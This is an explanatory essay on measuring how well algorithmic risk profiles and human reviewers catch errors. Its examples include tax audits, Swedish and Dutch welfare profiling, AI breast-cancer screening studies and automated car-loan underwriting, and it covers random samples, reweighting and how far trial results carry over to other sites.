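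Some of the loss may have come from audits that never happened. Suppose that 60% of the audits chosen by inspectors took place, compared with 43% of those chosen by the algorithm, and that missing audits count as finding nothing. (Only the 17-point gap is real; the rates are invented.) The missing audits alone would then reduce detected evasion by 28%. The algorithm's completed audits would also have to find about 26% less each to produce the World Bank figure, or 85% less to produce the other estimate. If inspectors put off cases they hadn't chosen themselves, the experiment partly measured their willingness to work with the algorithm. An agency that adopted the algorithm might meet the same reluctance, so that reluctance is still part of the algorithm's effect.

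Neither half of the programme was a random sample of firms. The results can still be used to compare the firms that inspectors and the algorithm picked, which was the purpose of the experiment. But they can't show what share of evasion either method missed, and even if inspectors did much better than the algorithm, they could have missed most of it.

### Sick children and Swedish parents

Swedish parents who stay home from work with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. The social insurance agency has checked random claims with employers and childcare providers since 2006. In 2014, it also began using a risk profile to select people to check. It cut the random checks from 93,150 in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017, keeping some to estimate how common errors were and to improve the profile.

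Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) reports the results for 2017. Staff found errors in 359 of the 1,065 randomly selected claims (34%), and for 64% of the 7,401 people the profile had selected. The profile therefore seems to have been almost twice as good as random selection at finding errors.

The random claims were a true random sample, but their error rate is a share of claims, while the profile's is a share of people. The agency's totals suggest that staff checked about two claims for each person the profile selected. If each claim independently had a 34% chance of error, 56% of people with two checked claims would have at least one error. Errors probably cluster among certain people, which would make the true benchmark lower than 56%, but a good part of the profile's apparent advantage could come from checking more claims per person.

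Counting wrong days per claim is fairer. Staff found about 0.54 wrong days per random claim and about 1.5 per claim selected by the profile, even when dividing by the larger of the agency's two counts of those selected claims. The profile was therefore better than chance at finding days that parents shouldn't have claimed.

The profile still found very few of the errors. Parents made 3.8 million claims in 2017, so an error rate of 34% implies about 1.3 million wrong claims. Even if every claim the profile selected had been wrong, it would have found at most about 1.5% of them. This low share reflects the agency's capacity more than the quality of the profile, since even a perfect profile could not have exceeded it with the same number of checks.

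Many errors were also small. The agency looked more closely at 1,013 of the random claims and found that 26.5% would have led to a wrong payment, some by only minutes. From these claims it estimated that 14.8% of all the days it paid for were wrong, at a cost of SEK 898 million a year. Checks based on the profile stopped about SEK 28 million.

### Who the profile selected

The random sample also showed that the profile treated groups differently. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* uses data from the inspectorate on 1,047 randomly selected people and 5,082 selected by the profile in 2017. The profile was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although women in the random sample didn't make more mistakes. Among people who had made no mistake, the profile was more than 1.7 times as likely to flag a woman as a man.

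Most of this would not have been visible from the selected cases alone. Among people the profile selected, men were only 1.08 times as likely as women to have made a mistake, so the profile looked almost equally accurate for both. The agency's fairness procedure relies partly on this kind of comparison. When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure, nearly every group passed the first step and all passed the second.

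Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, investigated the profile. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the investigation in November 2025 because Försäkringskassan had stopped using the profile that summer and had no plans to resume. Försäkringskassan still has a profile for sickness benefit. The agency's *Plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga FUT inom sjukpenning* (2026) sets out an evaluation of how accurate the checks based on that profile are and what they cost. The agency will also need to examine claims that the profile didn't select, to learn what it misses.

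### Two Dutch scoring systems

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to check whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really lived away. The profile scored students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, and those with high scores were more likely to get a home visit. DUO checked students with a migration background disproportionately often, and in 2024 the education minister apologized for indirect discrimination.

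That finding about who got checked comes from comparing the selected students with grant recipients in general, not from a randomized comparison of selection methods. It shows which students were checked more often. Finding out whether they had also broken the rules more often requires error rates from a random sample, as it did for Swedish women.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check to screen welfare applications more fairly. The city trained the model on past investigations, which were not a random sample of applications, so it could learn only from the kinds of cases officials had already chosen to investigate. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a pilot with real applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It was also no better than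 caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The pilot mainly compared the model with caseworkers, so it has the same limitation as the Senegalese experiment. A tie between the model and caseworkers doesn't show how many wrong applications both would miss.

### When the examiners are wrong

All these calculations assume that the examiner's findings are correct. But examiners miss some errors, and how much this matters depends on whether they miss them equally often in selected and random cases. In the example with 100,000 returns, the algorithm appeared to select 23% of the incorrect returns. The table shows what the true share would be if examiners detected only some of the errors.

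| Errors detected in selected returns | Errors detected in random returns | True share of wrong returns selected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 90% | 27% |

If examiners miss the same proportion of wrong returns in both groups, the agency underestimates the number of wrong returns, but the share selected stays the same. The second row could describe examiners who know why they received each case and look harder at those the algorithm flagged, which would make the algorithm seem better than it is. The third row is closer to the American situation, because random audits cover nearly the whole return while ordinary audits usually concentrate on a few issues. Elzayn and colleagues think this matters less than it might, because those are the issues where the IRS suspects an error.

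Examiners can also report errors in correct returns. If they do this for 1% of correct returns, about 10 of the 40 errors in the random sample are false, and the algorithm's true share is 29% rather than 23%. The same error rate hardly affects the results for the selected returns, because most of those are wrong.

Postal audits carry a serious risk of false findings. If a taxpayer doesn't answer by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the item in question. Some of those taxpayers were entitled to the credit they claimed, and Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. A model trained on these results could learn to predict who won't answer a letter.

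Some errors go undetected in both groups. Swedish parents claiming temporary parental benefit declare on their honour that their child is ill, and Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019) acknowledges that checks on this are missing or incomplete. An employer can confirm that the parent was off work and a preschool that the child was absent, but neither may know whether the child was sick. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), a randomized experiment from 2006 designed to uncover more hidden overuse, put overuse at 22.5% of the benefit's cost. The agency's estimate for 2017 was 14.8% of days. A lower estimate is what one would expect if ordinary checks miss some overuse, but the rules had changed in between, so the difference doesn't directly measure how much they miss.

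American random audits have a similar weakness because examiners are more likely to miss underreporting by people with the highest incomes. This matters less in a study of EITC claimants than it would in a study of the rich.

A random sample also can't show whether a mistake was deliberate unless someone investigates intent. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Swedish agency counted every claim in its random sample with at least two wrong days as fraud. Nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes met that definition, but only about 6% would have met a threshold of four days, so the estimate of fraud depended mostly on the threshold the agency chose.

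An agency can reduce some of these problems by mixing random and selected cases in one queue without telling examiners which are which, much as the heart-ultrasound trial hid the source of each tracing. All examiners would have to use the same checklist for both kinds of case. A second examiner could re-examine a sample of the cases to estimate how many errors the first one missed.

### Selection and correction

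Human review can correct an algorithm's mistakes only in the cases the algorithm selects. When journalists asked the Swedish agency about the people its profile wrongly flagged, it replied that selection was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. In the example with 100,000 returns, the algorithm selected 800 correct returns and left out 3,920 wrong ones. A perfect examiner would clear all 800 but never see the 3,920, and so would correct 17% of the 4,720 mistakes.

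Being selected for an audit can harm even people whom the examiner clears. In the United States, low-income taxpayers usually have their refunds frozen during an audit, and an audit can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for.

Random audits also don't show how close real examiners come to perfect accuracy. They test which cases are sent to an examiner and use the examiner's answer as the measure of truth, so they can't also test whether that answer is right. If examiners wrongly confirmed 200 of the algorithm's 800 false flags, the agency would record 200 more incorrect returns, and the algorithm would look more accurate than it is.

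Random audits also don't compare human review with an automated decision. To find out whether examiners improve on software that automatically refuses any credit it flags as doubtful, an agency would have to let a random sample of the refusals stand and send the rest to an examiner. Because the refusals would affect real people, the agency might prefer a paired design, in which the software's refusals are recorded but never carried out. In either design, independent staff would have to determine which decisions were correct.

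## Whether a result holds at other sites and with other reviewers

Suppose a benefits agency randomizes human review and finds that it prevents 0.59 errors per 100 claims. A second agency might get a different result, because the figure depends on the first agency's mix of claims, its algorithm, the threshold at which the algorithm flags a claim, its clerks, and the process that review replaced. The second agency can adjust for a different mix of claims with simple arithmetic, but most of the other differences require new measurements.

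### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the effect in New York is

Σ<sub>z</sub> (effect at age *z* in the trial) × (share of people aged *z* in New York)

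The same formula works for types of claim. Suppose review at the first agency prevents 0.1 errors per 100 clear claims and 5 per 100 borderline ones. Suppose also that borderline claims make up 10% of the first agency's caseload and 30% of the second's.

First agency: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59

Second agency: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.57

The second agency can make its estimate without collecting outcome data if it knows its share of borderline claims, but the estimate is less precise. Suppose the trial had 10,000 claims in each arm, 1,000 of them borderline, and review lowered the error rate from 10% to 5% on borderline claims and from 0.2% to 0.1% on clear ones. The margin of error would be about 0.25 percentage points for the first agency and 0.7 for the second, because the borderline claims carry three times as much weight in the second agency's estimate.

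The calculation also assumes that the second agency's clerks are as good as the first's. If they catch half as many errors, and neither group introduces any, review prevents only about 0.79 errors per 100 claims. Reweighting the claims would not have revealed this. The benefit falls further if clerks also introduce errors. Suppose that for every 100 borderline claims, the first agency's clerks caught 6 errors and introduced 1, and that for every 100 clear claims, they caught 0.3 and introduced 0.2. If the second agency's clerks caught half as many errors but introduced just as many, review there would prevent a net total of about 0.57 errors per 100 claims.

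*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind such calculations for medicines. The original study must be sound. Researchers must have measured every characteristic that changes the effect and differs between the settings. Every type of case in the new setting must have appeared in the study, and both settings must measure outcomes in the same way. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* adds that variation in how people receive the treatment must not affect outcomes, and that taking part in the study must not itself change them. Human review often fails to meet these two conditions. Adamson and colleagues advise against the calculation when the assumptions aren't reasonable, and suggest collecting new data if necessary.

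Groups with the same label at two sites can also respond differently. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial that groups people by language skill, which matters only because it is related to age. People in New York and Los Angeles with equal skill may differ in age, and so respond differently. An algorithm's risk score is the same kind of label. If the second agency's software gives the same claims lower scores, the claims it rates "borderline" will differ from the borderline claims in the trial.

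### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

MASAI's radiologists all worked at one reading unit. Three later studies of breast screening covered more sites, but none assigned AI at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study PRAIM. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* includes a deployment in London's National Health Service (NHS). *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports the American study ASSURE.

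| | Germany | London | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations analysed | 461,818 | 9,266 | 579,583 |
| Sites | 12 | 12 | 109 |
| Usual number of readers | Two | Two | One |
| Role of the AI | Supported one or both readers | Ran silently | Supported the reader and chose cases for a second look |
| Comparison | Readers chose when to use AI | AI and readers on the same images | Before and after |

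In PRAIM, which screened 463,094 women before exclusions, two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them submitted the report through the AI software. PRAIM therefore estimates what AI adds to double reading and doesn't measure the effect of removing a reader.

The AI software tagged examinations it rated as clearly normal, and radiologists could see the tag before choosing which program to use. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to other programs for the rest, which had better zoom and made it easier to share marks with colleagues. As a result, 47% of examinations in the control group lacked the normal tag, compared with 41% in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit from radiologists during data collection and changed their analysis plan.

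They addressed this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability *p* that an examination would get AI support, given its pair of radiologists and whether it had the tag. They then weighted each AI-supported examination by 1 − *p* and each control examination by *p*. If a pair used AI for 90 of 100 tagged examinations, those 90 count for 0.1 each and the other 10 for 0.9 each, so both groups have a total weight of 9.

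| Per 1,000 women | AI | Control | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The weighting more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a rise in recalls into a slight fall. It corrects a known bias, so the weighted figures are probably better, but the result depends heavily on the correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method with a placebo intervention and found almost no effect (0.8%), as expected if the method is unbiased. But the 95% interval was −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

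The weights also give little influence to radiologists who nearly always or almost never used AI. PRAIM therefore offers little evidence about how radiologists who avoided AI would perform in a programme that made it compulsory.

PRAIM involved 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five makers, so its result doesn't depend on one team. The software showed a warning when a radiologist cleared an examination that it had rated as highly suspicious, which happened in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the warning in the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of those rejections were mistakes.

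Radiologists also found cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal: 20 in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. The lower rate in the AI group could mean that the tag made radiologists less careful. However, the difference is close to what chance could produce, and the radiologists had chosen which examinations to read with AI.

### A threshold that failed in London

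From November 2023 to February 2024, Google's AI system analysed new mammograms at two London screening services without influencing anyone's care. The research team had set the system's threshold for flagging women using older images, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was flagging so many women that the team reset the threshold.

| Share of women flagged for recall | AI | First human reader |
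|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. The new threshold met this limit at the first service but not at the second. The AI still ranked breasts with cancer above those without about as well as before, so the main problem was the team's choice of threshold.

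Newer mammography machines were one likely cause. In the older images, the AI flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer model and 6.3% of those examined on an older model from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold of another AI system to images from three machines. The system flagged 23.5% of examinations from the Siemens machine but 5.0% of those from the Philips machine, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. With a separate threshold for each machine, it still missed 8 of the 33, even though the thresholds were chosen using the same images. Reweighting by AI score would give wrong results here, because the same score meant something different on each machine. Such differences may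 be common, since *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found varied settings and software versions among 498 British machines, though it didn't test their effect on AI.

The threshold also affects how many false alarms human reviewers have to handle. In the London arbitration study, arbitrators caught 74% of the AI's false alarms. According to Warren and colleagues, the developer had chosen each centre's threshold using 10,000 of that centre's own cases. A badly set threshold would give arbitrators many more false alarms, and nobody has measured how well they would handle them.

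The silent deployment was an easy way to discover the problem before it affected patients. It could not test how readers would respond to the AI, because they never saw its results. It was also too small to check whether the AI missed more cancers than expected. The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires about 150–200 cancers found at screening, and the deployment had 73.

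### One reader in the United States

American mammograms usually have one reader, so MASAI's 44% cut in readings, which came from removing second readers, can't carry over to American clinics. Its comparison of cancers found can't carry over either, because those clinics would be comparing one reader with AI to one reader without it, and MASAI had no arm with a single reader and no AI. American women also tend to be screened more frequently, often with three-dimensional images, and about 11% of them were recalled in ASSURE, compared with 2% of women in MASAI.

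ASSURE added human review instead of removing it. Radiologists read the images with AI support. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated above a certain threshold, a breast imaging specialist also reviewed it and could advise the radiologist to reconsider. This second review took place in 8% of examinations. Detection rose from 4.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change to 5.6 after it, an increase of 21.6% (95% interval 12.9% to 31.0%). The recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

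Even if all the extra cancers came from the second looks, that would be only about one for every 80 looks. Some of the gain probably came from the AI support at the first reading, and ASSURE can't separate the two effects. Its before-and-after design also can't rule out the effect of other changes between late 2021 and late 2022. After adjustment for the women's characteristics and their radiologists, the estimated gain was 1.29 cancers per 1,000, with an interval from 0.35 to 2.23. The practices' leaders picked the second reviewers for their experience and record, so a clinic that gave the task to whoever was free might gain less. Seven of the nine authors work for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

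MASAI removed a reader from most examinations, PRAIM kept both readers, and ASSURE added a second look to some examinations. Their gains in detection look similar (29% in MASAI, 17.6% in PRAIM and 21.6% in ASSURE), but because of these differences they should not be treated as three measurements of one effect.

The AI's role also matters across larger sets of studies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on old images. Recalls fell by 11% where AI sorted examinations by risk. Where AI acted as an independent reader, usually in place of the second radiologist, recalls rose by an estimated 12%, with an interval from a 10% fall to a 39% rise.

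Better American evidence should come from PRISM, a randomized trial that UC Davis Health (2025) is helping to lead. It will test whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms more accurately, so it probably won't measure how much the radiologists themselves contribute.

### Car loans in the pandemic

A result can also stop holding at the original site. The data from the car loan experiment, in which automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters, ended in July 2019. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) examined how automated underwriting performed once the pandemic began.

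Khoei had no random assignment, so the study uses credit-score cut-offs at two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services. At Nissan, for instance, software was noticeably more likely to handle a loan if the borrower's score was above 720. Borrowers just above and just below a cut-off should otherwise be similar, so comparing them is somewhat like a randomized comparison.

Among loans made before the pandemic, those with automated and human underwriting defaulted at similar rates near the cut-offs. Among loans made afterwards, automated ones defaulted more often, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36. The 36-month gap is surprisingly large, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted in that time.

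The figure is so large because Khoei's method divides the difference in defaults between the two sides of a cut-off by the difference in the chance of automation, much like dividing the effect of permission by the share of cases overridden. During the pandemic, crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automation by only about 5.5 points, so a difference in defaults of about 0.8 points becomes 14.3 points per automated loan. Any other difference between the two sides would also grow about 18-fold, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

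Khoei also found that defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 points more at lenders that automated everything than at lenders that used both methods. The two groups may differ in other ways, but this is a more plausible size for the effect.

During the pandemic, human underwriters made smaller and shorter-term loans than the software did. Khoei suggests that the underwriters foresaw layoffs and recognized that government support had inflated credit scores. That is plausible, but managers could also have told them to be stricter. The gap later narrowed, perhaps because lenders updated their models.

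The car loan experiment included no loans made in a pandemic, so reweighting its results could not have predicted this. Khoei's study compares human decisions with software decisions rather than reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, but it suggests a reason to keep some reviewers even when they prove unnecessary in a trial. The lenders with human underwriters moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Khoei attributes this to their staff having little spare capacity and new underwriters taking a long time to train.

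### Volunteer sites, small teams and software updates

All 12 PRAIM sites had already adopted the software, so their staff may have been more enthusiastic about it than staff elsewhere. Researchers can check whether volunteer sites had unusual error rates or workloads before a study, but enthusiasm is harder to measure. An agency with authority over its offices could avoid this problem by choosing the trial offices at random.

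A small team of reviewers limits what a trial can show, however many cases it has. Suppose that clerks prevent an average of 0.59 errors per 100 claims, but that individual clerks vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.5. A trial with 10 clerks leaves a margin of error of about 0.31 on the average clerk, even with unlimited claims. If the result is then used to predict how 5 clerks at another office will do, the margin is

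1.96 × 0.5 × √(1/10 + 1/5) ≈ 0.54

The other office's clerks might therefore prevent anywhere from almost no errors to more than one per 100 claims. A confidence interval that treats every claim as independent omits this variation. The omission matters for many trials of human review because they had few reviewers. MASAI had 16 radiologists, the heart-ultrasound trial had 10 cardiologists, and the Dane County trial had one judge.

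Software also changes faster than researchers can publish. The AI in PRAIM went through ten software updates during the study, and its models changed three times. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. MASAI used the older version, 1.7, and the newer one, 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024.

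| Cancers among examinations scored 1–7 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists at screening | 32 | 10 |
| Diagnosed later as interval cancers | 61 | 67 |
| Share found by radiologists | 34% | 13% |

These radiologists had read the images without AI, so their decisions were identical in both columns. Yet their measured error capture among low-scoring examinations fell from 34% to 13% when the software changed. The newer version gave higher scores to most of the cancers that people could see, so most of those it still rated as low risk were ones that people also missed. Some of these may not have been visible at screening.

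An update to the algorithm can make human review harmful. Suppose an algorithm gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong, and clerks correct 60% of those errors but wrongly change 0.8% of the correct outputs. They fix 120 errors and introduce about 80, so review removes about 40 errors overall. If an update halves the algorithm's errors and the clerks work exactly as before, they fix 60 errors and introduce about 80, so review adds about 20 errors overall.

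### What a trial should record

If a trial publishes only its average effect, other agencies cannot reweight the results to match their own mix of cases. The trial should report results for each type of case and define the types by facts such as the kind of benefit or the missing documents, not by the algorithm's score alone. It should also give the algorithm's version and threshold, with the date of every change. Sossavi and colleagues tried to collect these details from each study they pooled, along with the number and experience of the radiologists and the volume of arbitration.

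*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study at one American institution, describes its reviewers well. Ten specialists with 5 to 21 years of experience read the mammograms, none had used an AI tool for mammography before, and no one arbitrated their decisions. A trial should also report how many cases each reviewer handled and how long they had for each.

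If a trial reports override rates by type of case and direction of the change, a new site can compare its reviewers with the trial's. Suppose clerks overrode 2% of outputs in the trial but override only 1% at the new agency. The new agency's algorithm may make fewer errors, or its clerks may miss more of them. The agency could find out which by reworking a random sample of claims.
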